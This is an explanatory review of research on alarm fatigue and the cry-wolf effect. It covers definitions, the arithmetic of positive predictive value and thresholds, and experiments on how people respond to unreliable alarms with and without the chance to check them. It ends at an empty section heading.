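# Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect in human responses to automated alerts

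## What alarm fatigue is and why most alarms are false

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms in people who have already received many of them. The alarm can be a tone from a heart monitor, a light in a cockpit, a siren, a warning box in a doctor's prescribing software, or a prompt for an engineer to approve an AI agent's next action. People respond late, ignore some alarms, turn down the volume, or switch the alarm off. When the alert is a request for permission, alarm fatigue usually takes the form of approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many routine requests get into the habit of approving them without examining them.

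The cry-wolf effect is the part of alarm fatigue that comes from learning that alarms are often false. The name comes from Aesop's shepherd boy, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz began studying the effect in the laboratory in the 1980s. Alarm fatigue is broader, since a nurse who has stopped noticing a tone after ten hours of it has alarm fatigue even if every alarm was real.

Medicine has no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it loosely or didn't define it. Their working definition describes a progression from repeated exposure, through sensory overload and emotional strain, to reduced responsiveness. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives a shorter definition in its standard for medical alarms, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020): a situation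 in which frequent alarm signals desensitize the operator, who may then fail to perceive a signal, recognize it or act on it.

Both definitions include a cause. If desensitization is part of what "alarm fatigue" means, using the term assumes that desensitization makes people respond less. The term should describe only the reduced response, because that response could have several causes.

### Three causes under one name

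Sensory habituation means that people notice a recurring alarm less, whether or not they trust it. Learned distrust is the belief, often correct, that an alarm the person hears clearly is probably false. Under overload, a person may notice an alarm and believe it but have no time to respond.

Habituation, distrust and overload have different remedies. A new tone might cure habituation, but it won't restore the trust of a nurse who has learned that the monitor is usually wrong. Fewer false alarms should restore that trust, but they would not help a control room that gets forty true alarms in a minute. IEC calls this an alarm flood, meaning more signals in a period than operators can manage, and lists it as one possible cause of alarm fatigue. The number of alarms that makes a flood depends partly on who receives them. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*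 (2025), which draws on interviews with intensive care nurses, traces overload to a gap between the demands of alarms and the nurse's resources, and newcomers often start with this gap because they lack experience.

People who work with alerts describe all three. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about the warnings in their hospitals' record systems. Some doctors no longer noticed alerts they had grown used to. Others recognized an alert by its title or layout and dismissed it by habit; as one put it, "I just know that this is not relevant to me." Others complained of the effort of reading and interpreting alerts. Many of the doctors who dismissed alerts at a glance did not feel fatigued. This is a problem for research on hospital alarms, because Michels and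 colleagues found that questionnaires were the most common way to measure alarm fatigue. A questionnaire about strain could easily miss a doctor who dismisses every alert without feeling strained.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, with more than 1.2 million reminders about vaccines, screening tests and the like. If overload was the cause, clinicians should accept fewer reminders when they had more work, more complex work or more uninformative reminders. If repeated exposure was the cause, they should accept a newly launched reminder often at first and less often over time.

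The fading did not appear in the six new reminders that they could follow. The number of patients or visits made no difference either. But the likelihood of acceptance dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

This is evidence against the idea that responses simply wear off with repetition. But six reminders are not many, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The finding about reminders is less useful for telling overload apart from distrust. Ancker and colleagues counted repeated reminders as a source of overload, because clinicians have to dismiss them, but also compared them to false alarms.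 A clinician who had a good reason to reject a reminder will probably reject it again when it reappears, even with plenty of time to consider it.

### False alarms and nonactionable alarms

A false alarm sounds when the condition it signals is absent. For example, an electrode slips off a patient's chest and the monitor registers a flat line, but the heart is fine. In its medical standard, the IEC calls this an invalid or "false positive" alarm condition, and it calls a danger that produces no alarm a "false negative". A true positive requires a valid triggering event in the patient, the equipment or the alarm system, according to the IEC draft of the 2020 amendment.

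A nonactionable alarm calls for no intervention, either because it is false or because the condition is real but harmless. Under the IEC test, an alarm is actionable if a panel of experts would agree that the operator must act within the time its priority implies to prevent harm. A high-priority alarm for a real problem that can wait an hour is therefore nonactionable, because the priority was wrong. An alarm for a condition the bedside nurse already knows about is also nonactionable. A false alarm is never actionable, even if someone has to fix the electrode to prevent another.

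Researchers do not all follow the IEC standard, which counts both going to assess the patient and resetting an unsuitable alarm limit as actions. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, count neither, only interventions against a physiological decline, so the same ward would have fewer actionable alarms under their definition. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* (2023) uses "non-actionable" only for technically valid alarms and calls invalid ones "false". *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) gives a figure of about 820 alarms per intensive care patient per day, over 80% of them nonactionable. Because definitions differ, such a figure means little unless readers know who counted the alarms and how.

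The literature review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022) reports that most work on reducing the number of alarms addresses only whether they are technically correct, not whether they are clinically relevant. The difference between a false alarm and an irrelevant one may matter little to the person who has to respond. *A.1 General guidance*, the annex explaining the standard committee's reasoning, identifies false and unhelpful alarms together as the leading reason people disable alarms. Some operators effectively disable an alarm by setting its limit to a value so extreme that the alarm will hardly ever sound.

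### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

When most of a monitor's alarms are false, the rarity of the danger usually explains this better than a flaw in the monitor does.

A detector's hit rate, H, is the share of real dangers for which it gives an alarm. Its false alarm rate, F, is the share of safe cases for which it gives an alarm. The name is easily misread as the share of alarms that are false, which is a different quantity. The base rate, b, describes the setting rather than the detector, and is the share of all monitored cases in which the danger is present.

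The person who answers the alarms directly sees only how often an alarm turns out to be true. The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value (PPV), which many experiments call "alarm reliability". Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators can roughly estimate the PPV from experience, but not the hit rate and false alarm rate behind it.

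The PPV follows from the other three. A fraction b of all cases is dangerous, and the detector gives an alarm in a fraction H of those, which makes bH true alarms per case. The remaining 1 − b are safe, and the detector gives an alarm in a fraction F of them, which makes (1 − b)F false ones. So:

PPV = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

Even a detector that most people would call good can give mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. If a detector with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real dangers, it catches 99 of the dangers. It also gives an alarm in 5% of the 99,900 safe cases, which is 4,995 false alarms. Of the 5,094 alarms, 99 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 2%.

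With the same detector, the PPV would be 17% if 1 case in 100 were dangerous instead of 1 in 1,000, and 69% if 1 in 10 were. For half of the alarms to be true, nearly 5% of all cases would have to be dangerous, and most things that deserve an alarm are much rarer than that. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that rear-end collisions are so uncommon that only a small proportion of warnings will precede a real one, even with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate.

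An alarm with a PPV of 2% still has value, because the chance of danger is 1 in 1,000 before it sounds and about 1 in 51 afterwards, nearly twenty times as high. Silence is even more reliable. Only one of the 94,906 cases without an alarm is a missed danger, so the share of silent cases that are truly safe (the negative predictive value) is almost 100%.

### The threshold

A detector typically computes a score, such as a heart rate or a measure of how suspicious a file looks, and gives an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A designer can eliminate most of the 4,995 false alarms by raising the threshold, but this also eliminates some true alarms. How many of each are lost depends on how far apart the scores of safe and dangerous cases are. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, often assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. On that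 assumption, the detector in the example would behave as follows at four thresholds, from low to high.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

Each row is the same technology. To reach a PPV of 45% the designer has to accept 19 missed dangers where there was one.

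Whether to raise the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the first row to the second removes 3,996 false alarms and adds four misses, or about a thousand fewer false alarms for each added miss. If a false alarm takes a minute of somebody's time and a miss may lead to a death, the designer will accept a thousand lost minutes to prevent one miss, and will keep the threshold low. Designers usually reason this way, so they build sensitive flags, which are automated alerts with low thresholds that miss few dangers and raise many false alarms.

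The calculation treats an alarm as equivalent to a rescue, although someone still has to respond, and it assumes that people respond equally well in every row of the table. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds*, argue that choosing the threshold as if the device decided alone can make the human's decisions worse. Their example is a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest trace of smoke in order to reduce deaths, so the household learns to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite earlier work by Robert Sorkin and David Woods for the similar point that a person with a detector may do better than the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

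In the example, the lowest threshold catches 99 dangers and the next one catches 95. If people answered every alarm at the higher threshold but ignored just 5% of them, at random, at the lower one, the lower threshold would save fewer lives and produce five times as many false alarms.

The outcome therefore depends on people's compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and their reliance, which is staying passive while it is silent. In the example, people can fully rely on the silence, but deciding whether to comply is hard. Sometimes they can cross-check, which means looking at other information to see whether an alarm is true before acting on it. Sometimes they can't, and Manzey and colleagues give the examples of a remote smoke detector and an icing alert in a cockpit.

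A person who cannot cross-check alarms, and who weighs the harm of missed dangers against the burden of needless responses, would treat all alarms that look alike the same way. With 50 false alarms for every true one, it is better to answer all of them if a missed danger is more than about 50 times as bad as a needless response, and otherwise to answer none. Responding to nearly all alarms or to nearly none is called extreme responding. The alternative is probability matching, which means responding to about the same share of alarms as one believes to be true. At a PPV of 2%, someone who did this by picking alarms blindly would answer about a hundred of the 5,094 alarms and catch, on average, only two of the 99 dangers that the detector had found.

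We can calculate the consequences of each of these policies, but we have to observe people to learn which one they adopt when they know that most alarms are false.

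## Experiments in which alarms cannot be checked

The effect of an unreliable alarm on people's responses is easiest to measure when the alarm is their only source of information. A nurse who can also look at the patient may respond to what she sees, which makes it impossible to tell how much the alarm contributed. Psychologists have therefore run experiments in which participants receive only a warning and must either act on it or ignore it.

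### Cancelled shocks

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied fear by threatening participants with a painful electric shock and then cancelling it, which made the threat a false alarm. Each false alarm lowered people's trust in the warnings, according to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a *Nautilus* article on faulty disaster sirens.

Breznitz looked for the effect in both people's fear and their protective behavior. In one version, three warnings, A, B and C, preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to take a protective step, which they could do at any time before the shock. Most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began, although they could have waited to see whether the threat would persist. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was the key to how fear and protective behavior were related, so in the next experiment he used the instructions to change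 how long people had to decide.

The early decisions matter for the cry-wolf effect because someone who decides at the first signal has to go by their existing trust in the warnings, which earlier false alarms have damaged.

Breznitz also varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and he tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. But we can't tell from a loss of trust after a cancelled shock how people's responses depend on the share of alarms that are false. To find that out, an experimenter has to set the PPV and hold it steady over many alarms.

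### Slower responses at low PPVs

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, did this with bonuses and penalties instead of shocks. Participants performed a background tracking task that was interrupted by warnings of varying PPV. The payments rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings, so participants had to decide how readily to leave the tracking task to respond to a warning.

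According to a review by Manzey and colleagues, participants responded mostly quickly when the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) was 0.39 or higher, and mostly slowly when it was 0.25, the lowest value in the experiment. At middle-to-low PPVs, response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow. This suggests that participants had two ways of responding and chose the slower one more often as the PPV fell, rather than slowing down slightly with each drop.

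Getty and colleagues judged these strategies to be essentially optimal for the payments on offer. A little algebra shows why a sharp switch makes sense. Suppose that a quick response to a true warning gains an amount B, and that a quick response to a false one costs an amount C in spoiled tracking. If a share p of warnings is true, responding quickly gains on average

pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive only when p is greater than C / (B + C). Above that value a person should always hurry, and below it never. If the participants' switching point lay somewhere between 0.25 and 0.39, they behaved as though a quick response to a true warning was worth between 1.6 and 3 times what a needless one cost.

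So neither 0.39 nor 0.25 is a natural limit of human trust, and the switching point should fall if the bonus for a fast response were doubled. The payments rewarded participants for responding slowly at a PPV of 0.25, so those who did were not being careless. At least some of the cry-wolf effect is therefore a sensible response to a poor alarm when there is other work to do, rather than a failing that better training would remove.

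### The case for probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, looked at whether people responded at all, as well as how fast. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task of mental and physical coordination. Alarms went off while the students worked, each combining a green, yellow or red light with a cockpit sound of matching urgency. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

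About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none. According to Manzey and colleagues, these students responded to all of them when 75% were true and to none when 25% were.

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a doctoral dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that besides PPV, the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed how often people responded, though only modestly.

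If nine people in ten match, the cry-wolf effect is gradual within each person. When the PPV of a hospital's monitors fell from 50% to 40%, nearly every nurse would answer somewhat fewer alarms. If people are extreme responders, each has a threshold PPV below which they stop responding, so the same drop could make one nurse stop altogether and leave most of the staff unaffected. Both patterns could produce the same average response rate.

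The 90% figure may count too many people as matchers. The other 10% were all-or-none responders, so the two groups make up the whole sample, which suggests that anyone who was not all-or-none was counted as a matcher. But a student who answers 60% of alarms when 25% are true is neither matching nor responding all-or-none. Finding out how many people actually match requires comparing each person's response rate with the PPV.

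### Matching on average, and person by person

Manzey and colleagues made that comparison in the first of their four experiments, in which 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. One job was ordering chemicals. The screen showed how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed, and the student had 15 seconds to work out the difference in their head and order it. The other job was quality control. About six containers a minute passed a checkpoint, and an automatic system gave each one a green light or a red alarm. The student then had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it go, and could not look inside.

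All five groups used the same detector, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. The experimenters varied the proportion of bad containers to give the groups PPVs (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These figures imply that about 5% of containers were bad in the group with the lowest PPV and 82% in the group with the highest.

The students also knew how good their alarm was. They practiced on 100 containers with a buzzer that sounded after each wrong decision, and then estimated the numbers of true and false alarms, mostly quite accurately. After the experimenters showed them the real numbers, the students worked through two blocks of 100 containers without the buzzer. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the student had let a bad container through or reworked a good one.

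By the second block, students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16% of them, while those in the 0.7 and 0.9 groups answered almost all of theirs. In the groups with PPVs up to 0.5, the average response rates looked like almost ideal probability matching.

Most of the individual students, however, ignored or answered nearly all of their alarms. Manzey and colleagues classed a student as an extreme responder if they ignored or answered at least 90% of alarms, and called everything in between a mixed strategy. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 3 answered nearly all, and 16 used a mixed strategy. Of the 21 students whose alarms had a higher PPV, 16 answered nearly all and 5 used a mixed strategy. In total, 35 of the 56 students were extreme responders, compared with the one in ten that Bliss and colleagues had reported.

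A group's average response rate can match the PPV even when no member's rate does. If seven people out of ten ignore every alarm and three answer every alarm, the group answers 30% of alarms, which would look like perfect matching at a PPV of 0.3.

Even the mixers were not very good matchers. They answered more alarms than matching would predict in every group that had any:

| PPV | Average share of alarms that mixers answered | Excess over matching |
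|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.3 | 47% | 17 points |
| 0.5 | 66% | 16 points |
| 0.7 | 84% | 14 points |

In the analysis by Manzey and colleagues, the mixers at a PPV of 0.3 were the only group whose response rates did not differ significantly from the PPV. But there were only five of them, and their average response rate was further from the PPV than any other group's. In such a small group, the lack of a significant difference is very weak evidence that they were matching their response rates to the PPV.

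At a PPV of 0.1, however, the scoring counts a perfect matcher as an extreme responder, because a perfect matcher ignores 90% of alarms. Some of the 16 who ignored nearly all alarms may therefore have been matchers. This can't explain the students who did the same at 0.3 and 0.5, where matching is easy to distinguish from ignoring nearly all alarms.

The two research groups may also disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. James Bliss later reviewed his own studies and, according to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, found extreme responding in up to 52% of participants when they could not check alarms and at most 12% when they could. The review covered only PPVs from 0.5 to 0.75, but its results fit the idea that people who have only the alarm to go on tend to settle on a fixed policy.

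### Distrust without overload

In the chemical plant experiment, bad containers set off more alarms than good ones, so the groups with more bad containers heard more alarms in total. Based on the hit rate and false alarm rate, the total was about 42 alarms per 100 containers for a student in the 0.1 group and about 73 for a student in the 0.9 group.

The students who got the fewest alarms ignored the most. If sensory habituation or overload from the number of alarms were the cause, the students who got the most alarms would have ignored the most. Of the three causes of alarm fatigue, only learned distrust fits this result, which is good evidence that the cry-wolf effect exists independently of the other two. Habituation and overload may still matter on a hospital ward, where alarms go on for twelve hours instead of half an hour.

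The false alarms made students doubt the red light but not the green one. In the three groups where a green light was right at least 86% of the time, every student relied on it, whether the PPV of the red light was 0.1 or 0.5. When the green light was right only 41% of the time, two of ten students sent nearly all green-lit containers for rework.

An online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, had a similar outcome with seasonal weather forecasts. Participants received ten forecasts and could spend points on protection against an extreme season. They bought less protection when forecasts raised many false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts missed many extreme seasons, participants bought more, whether or not a warning had come, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season. Manzey and colleagues disagree that the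 two kinds of trust are this separate, citing several experiments in which false alarms also made people rely less on the absence of an alarm.

### What matching costs

Suppose a share p of alarms is true, and a person answers a share r of them with no way to tell which are which. They are right when they answer a true alarm and when they ignore a false one, so their share of correct decisions is

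rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

which is the same as (1 − p) + r(2p − 1). When fewer than half of the alarms are true, 2p − 1 is negative, and every additional alarm the person answers makes the total worse. The best they can do is answer none. When more than half are true, the best they can do is answer all of them.

A person who probability-matches responds to alarms at a rate (r) equal to the PPV (p), and so responds correctly to a proportion p² + (1 − p)² of them. At a PPV of 0.25, that is 0.0625 + 0.5625, or 62.5%, while someone who ignores every alarm is correct 75% of the time.

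| PPV | Correct if the person ignores all | Correct if the person answers all | Correct if the person matches | True alarms the matcher skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 82% | 10% |

The last column may be the most important. Out of 100 alarms at a PPV of 0.25, 25 are true, and a matcher who cannot tell true alarms from false ones answers only about 6 of the true ones and skips the other 19.

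The number of correct decisions is the wrong measure of matching, because a missed danger is usually worse than a wasted trip. Giving misses more weight still doesn't favor matching. It only changes whether answering every alarm or answering none is best, as with the detector whose PPV was 2%. At a PPV of 0.25, answering every alarm is best if a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless response, and answering none is best below that ratio. Matching does as well as the better of the two only at exactly that ratio.

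The same calculation makes the students in the chemical plant experiment look a little more sensible, because at a PPV of exactly 0.5 no policy earns more points from the alarms than any other. Manzey and colleagues describe ignoring alarms as the rational strategy at PPVs of 0.5 or less, and find it remarkable that 16 students mixed instead. Seven of those 16 were in the 0.5 group, where mixing could lose them only a little time for arithmetic. The other nine, in the 0.1 and 0.3 groups, gave up points on the alarms by mixing.

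Ignoring alarms freed some time. Students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less completed more chemical orders than students with higher-PPV alarms, who were busy answering them.

### Why people mix

Probability matching also occurs in guessing games unrelated to alarms. Ellerby and Tunney (2019), in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, give the example of a die with four red sides and two green ones. Someone who bets on red every time is right on about 67 of 100 rolls. Many people instead bet on red about two thirds of the time and are right on about 56.

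One explanation is that people look for patterns. Someone who thinks that red tends to follow two greens has a reason to vary their bets, and if the pattern were real, varying them could beat always betting on red. In an earlier experiment, Ellerby and Tunney found that many participants reported seeing patterns in a random sequence. But these participants chose no differently from the others, which counts against the explanation. Other researchers have defended it. It seems unlikely to explain the results of the chemical plant experiment, because the alarms came in random order and the students had seen a table of how many would be false.

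In that earlier experiment, people who went by intuition tended to match, while those who worked out a strategy tended to bet on the likelier outcome every time. One interpretation is that matching is the first answer that comes to mind and that overriding it takes deliberate thought. This might help explain why Bliss and colleagues saw so much matching among students who were busy with a demanding task, although that task differed from the one in the chemical plant in more than difficulty.

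Ellerby and Tunney suggest that the intuition comes from foraging. If two patches of forest produce seven and three pieces of food a day, and a forager can visit only one patch daily, the richer patch is the better choice on the first two days. By the third day, nine pieces have built up in the poorer patch, so it becomes the better choice. If the forager can carry at most ten pieces a day, the best long-run division of visits is exactly seven to three. Spreading choices in proportion to the reward is a good habit wherever uncollected rewards accumulate. Earlier rolls of a die don't affect later ones, and the same was true of the containers at the plant, where ignoring five alarms in a row did not make the sixth more likely to be true.

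Manzey and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for mixed responses to alarms. They think the mixers were reluctant to ignore alarms outright, so they answered some out of respect for what an alarm means and skipped others to get on with the arithmetic. Unlike the guessing-game theories, this explains why the mixers answered too many alarms at every PPV. A habit of matching should produce response rates near the PPV, some too high and some too low. Reluctance also fits better with the three students who answered nearly every alarm when between 50% and 90% were false. The results of *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment in *Human Factors*, fit better with reluctance too. People in that experiment partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but kept responding to invalid warnings until the end.

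Reluctance alone does not fully explain why students would answer some alarms and ignore others, though. Someone who privately thinks a missed bad container is much worse than a needless rework should answer every alarm. To produce a mixture, the reluctance has to compete with something that varies from one alarm to the next, and the arithmetic task is a plausible candidate. A container stayed at the checkpoint for five seconds, and a student might be halfway through a subtraction when one alarm arrived and idle when another did. If students answered the alarms that came at a convenient moment, their response rates would fall between the extremes without any matching. Testing this would require a record of what each student was doing when each alarm went off, in addition to the response rates.

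### How far the results carry

The stakes in these experiments mostly favor ignoring alarms. In the chemical plant experiment, participants lost two points for letting a bad container through, the same as for reworking a good one. The bonus was at most €8, on top of a basic payment of €7. At a PPV of 0.3, a student who responded to some alarms and ignored others at the average rate made about nine more wrong decisions per block than one who ignored every alarm. That is a small loss in return for the comfort of not ignoring every alarm. Manzey and colleagues limit their claim that ignoring alarms is rational to cases where misses are not dramatically worse than false alarms, and say that it is not rational with respect to safety.

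Hospital monitors and cockpits have alarms because missing a real problem there is far worse than missing one in these experiments. A nurse who ignored 90% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 would be making a very different choice from a student who did the same for points. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people adjust their responses to the PPV, but much weaker evidence about the PPV at which professionals would stop responding. If professionals weigh consequences the way participants in the tracking experiment did, that PPV should be far lower when lives depend on the alarm. Breznitz's participants faced something worse than a lost bonus and still lost trust, but their loss of trust doesn't show how often they would have responded to alarms.

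The participants in the chemical-plant and cockpit-alarm experiments were students, who had no professional duty to respond and were not responsible for any patients or passengers. That probably makes them readier to ignore alarms than a nurse would be. They also had only about half an hour to learn that a particular tone means nothing, whereas a nurse has had years.

Dangers were also far more common than they usually are at work. Even in the group with the worst alarms, one container in twenty was bad, so each student got about four true alarms in each block of roughly 13 minutes. Someone watching for a rare failure may go weeks without a true alarm. The students also knew their alarm's PPV almost exactly because the experimenters told them, whereas an operator has to infer it from experience that may include no true alarms.

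The students could respond to an alarm or ignore it, but they couldn't inspect the container first, which makes the experiments easy to interpret. When Manzey and colleagues let other students inspect it, hardly any went on ignoring alarms, even at a PPV of 0.1.

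## Experiments in which alarms can be checked, and the effect of workload

In three more experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students in the simulated chemical plant inspect a container before deciding what to do with it, much as an operator can read the gauge behind a warning. Most of the cry-wolf effect disappeared, but some came back when the students had more work.

### Checking instead of ignoring

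Eighty students took part in the simplest version, 16 at each of five PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. A student who doubted a light could click a button and pick the container from a list. Two seconds later the screen showed an image of the heat inside the container. The image was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds in all, during which the student could not order chemicals.

Manzey and colleagues expected students to check alarms most often at a PPV of 0.5, where it is hardest to guess whether an alarm is true. They expected most students to ignore nearly all alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and obey nearly all of them at 0.9, since each strategy would be right 90% of the time at that PPV without checking.

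The predictions were correct only for the high PPVs. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block, and none ignored 90%. The students also ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, whereas alarm fatigue would have led them to ignore more.

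As a result, the students whose alarms had the lowest PPVs made the most accurate decisions. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, compared with 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9, where students more often acted without checking. Bliss's review found that extreme responding is rarer when people can check alarms, and this experiment extends that finding to the low PPVs common at work.

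Students may still have missed some dangers, even with 98% of their responses correct. Those who checked an alarm always responded correctly, so every mistake involved an unchecked alarm. Only one alarm in ten was true at that PPV, so if all the mistakes were ignored true alarms, students missed about a fifth of the true ones. That is an upper limit, since some of the mistakes may have been needless rework.

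### Which mistakes people tolerate

A little algebra shows when checking is worth the time. Suppose that a missed danger costs m, a needless response costs f, and a check costs k in lost time. If a share p of alarms is true and checks are always accurate, ignoring an alarm costs pm on average, acting on it at once costs (1 − p)f, and checking it costs k. Checking is the cheapest of the three when p lies between

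k / m and 1 − k / f

In the chemical plant, m and f were equal, so the range of PPVs at which checking is worthwhile is centered on 0.5. Anyone who checks at a PPV of 0.1 should therefore also check at 0.9.

The students didn't behave this way. At 0.9 they most often reworked the container at once, and five of the 16 students did this for nearly all of their alarms in the second block. They accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but students at 0.1 would not accept the same risk of letting a bad one through.

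Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have felt that missing a bad container was worse than the points implied, perhaps because the instructions told them they were running a chemical plant. Or people may generally prefer to do what an automated aid suggests, so that a mistake made by obeying it feels more forgivable than one made by ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues mention early support for the second explanation from other experiments in their laboratory.

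The results for green lights in this experiment fit the first explanation better. When 2% of green lights were wrong, students checked almost none of them, but when 7% were wrong, they checked about 40%. Obeying a green light means doing nothing, so a preference for obeying the aid should have made students more tolerant of the risk that the light was wrong. A fear of missing something explains the checks on both green and red lights.

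Manzey and colleagues call the checking at low PPVs "over-checking", because it took time from the other task. Students in the groups with PPVs up to 0.5 sent about 61 correct orders per block, compared with about 75 when they had no way to check, which lost them 21 points at 1.5 points an order. At a PPV of 0.1, a student with about 42 alarms gained about 13 points by checking, because 98% of responses were right, compared with 90% for ignoring every alarm. So over-checking at 0.1 probably lost about eight points per block, though it would have been worthwhile for anyone who thought a miss was just over one and a half times as bad as the scoring did. At 0.3, the same calculation gives a gain of about 47 points, well above the 21 lost.

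Outside the laboratory, missing a real danger is usually far worse than making an unnecessary check. Even at a PPV of 2%, checking an alarm is better than ignoring it if a missed danger is more than 50 times as bad as the time lost to a check. Each check is therefore easy to justify, but someone still needs enough time to do them all.

### A longer check and a heavier load

Manzey and colleagues made checking harder in two ways, each with 60 new students, 12 at each PPV.

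In one experiment, students had to inspect both the temperature and the pressure of a container to check an alarm, which increased the time per check from about eight seconds to 14. They checked fewer alarms, but the longer check explained only about 3% of the variation in checking that was not due to PPV. Checking remained the most common response at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

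The students with the longer check had little reason to give up checking, because the extra seconds apparently didn't reduce their correct orders by much. They sent about 59 in their single block, the same as students with the shorter check had sent in their first block. Fourteen seconds is also short compared with walking down a corridor to look at a patient, so people might still stop checking alarms when a check takes longer.

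In the other experiment, the students had a third task besides the alarms and the orders, which was to exchange the coolant in parts of the plant. Each exchange involved opening and closing valves in a fixed sequence and took at least 40 seconds. The difference in checking between this experiment and the one with 80 students was about four times as large, at 13% of the variation.

At a PPV of 0.1, students now ignored most of their alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 0.7 and 0.9, students responded to most alarms by reworking immediately, without checking. Checking was still the most common response at 0.3 and 0.5. Students also still feared misses, since they checked more alarms at 0.3 than at 0.7, even though acting on the likelier possibility without checking carried the same 30% risk of error in both groups.

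This roughly matches the algebraic prediction. The students earned about 163 points per block from their other tasks, compared with about 92 in the experiment with 80 students, so they lost more points for each second spent on a check. A higher k raises the lower limit and lowers the upper limit of the range of PPVs at which checking is worthwhile.

The pattern also helps to separate distrust from overload. *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments*, a study of brain activity, describes evidence that people respond more slowly and less accurately when they do two demanding tasks at once. The busy students rarely ignored alarms at PPVs of 0.3 and above, where alarms were more frequent. If they had failed to notice alarms because they were overloaded, they should have missed them at every PPV. The extra work seems to have made them unwilling to spend time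 on alarms that they knew were mostly false.

The size of this effect is uncertain because it was measured in only 12 students. If 3 of 12 people ignore nearly all alarms, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

Earlier work offers some support. In *Behavioural implications of alarm mistrust as a function of task workload* (2000), James Bliss and Mariea Dunn combined false alarms with a demanding main task. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* reports that participants did a set of coordination tasks three times, at increasing difficulty, while responding to alarms that came at a low, medium or high rate. According to Manzey and colleagues, the cry-wolf effect grew stronger as the workload rose. But if everyone went from the easiest level to the hardest, they had also heard the most false alarms by the time they were busiest,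 so longer exposure could explain some of the increase.

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* reports a similar relationship among 30 people providing patient care. Those who felt a heavier workload answered fewer alarms, with a correlation of −0.54, so workload accounted for 29% of the variation in responses. But half of the participants worked with default alarm settings and half with settings adapted to the patient, which produced fewer alarms. The correlation covers both groups, so it may largely reflect the difference in settings, and it can't show that a busy person would ignore more alarms if the alarms stayed the same.

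### When the check is unreliable

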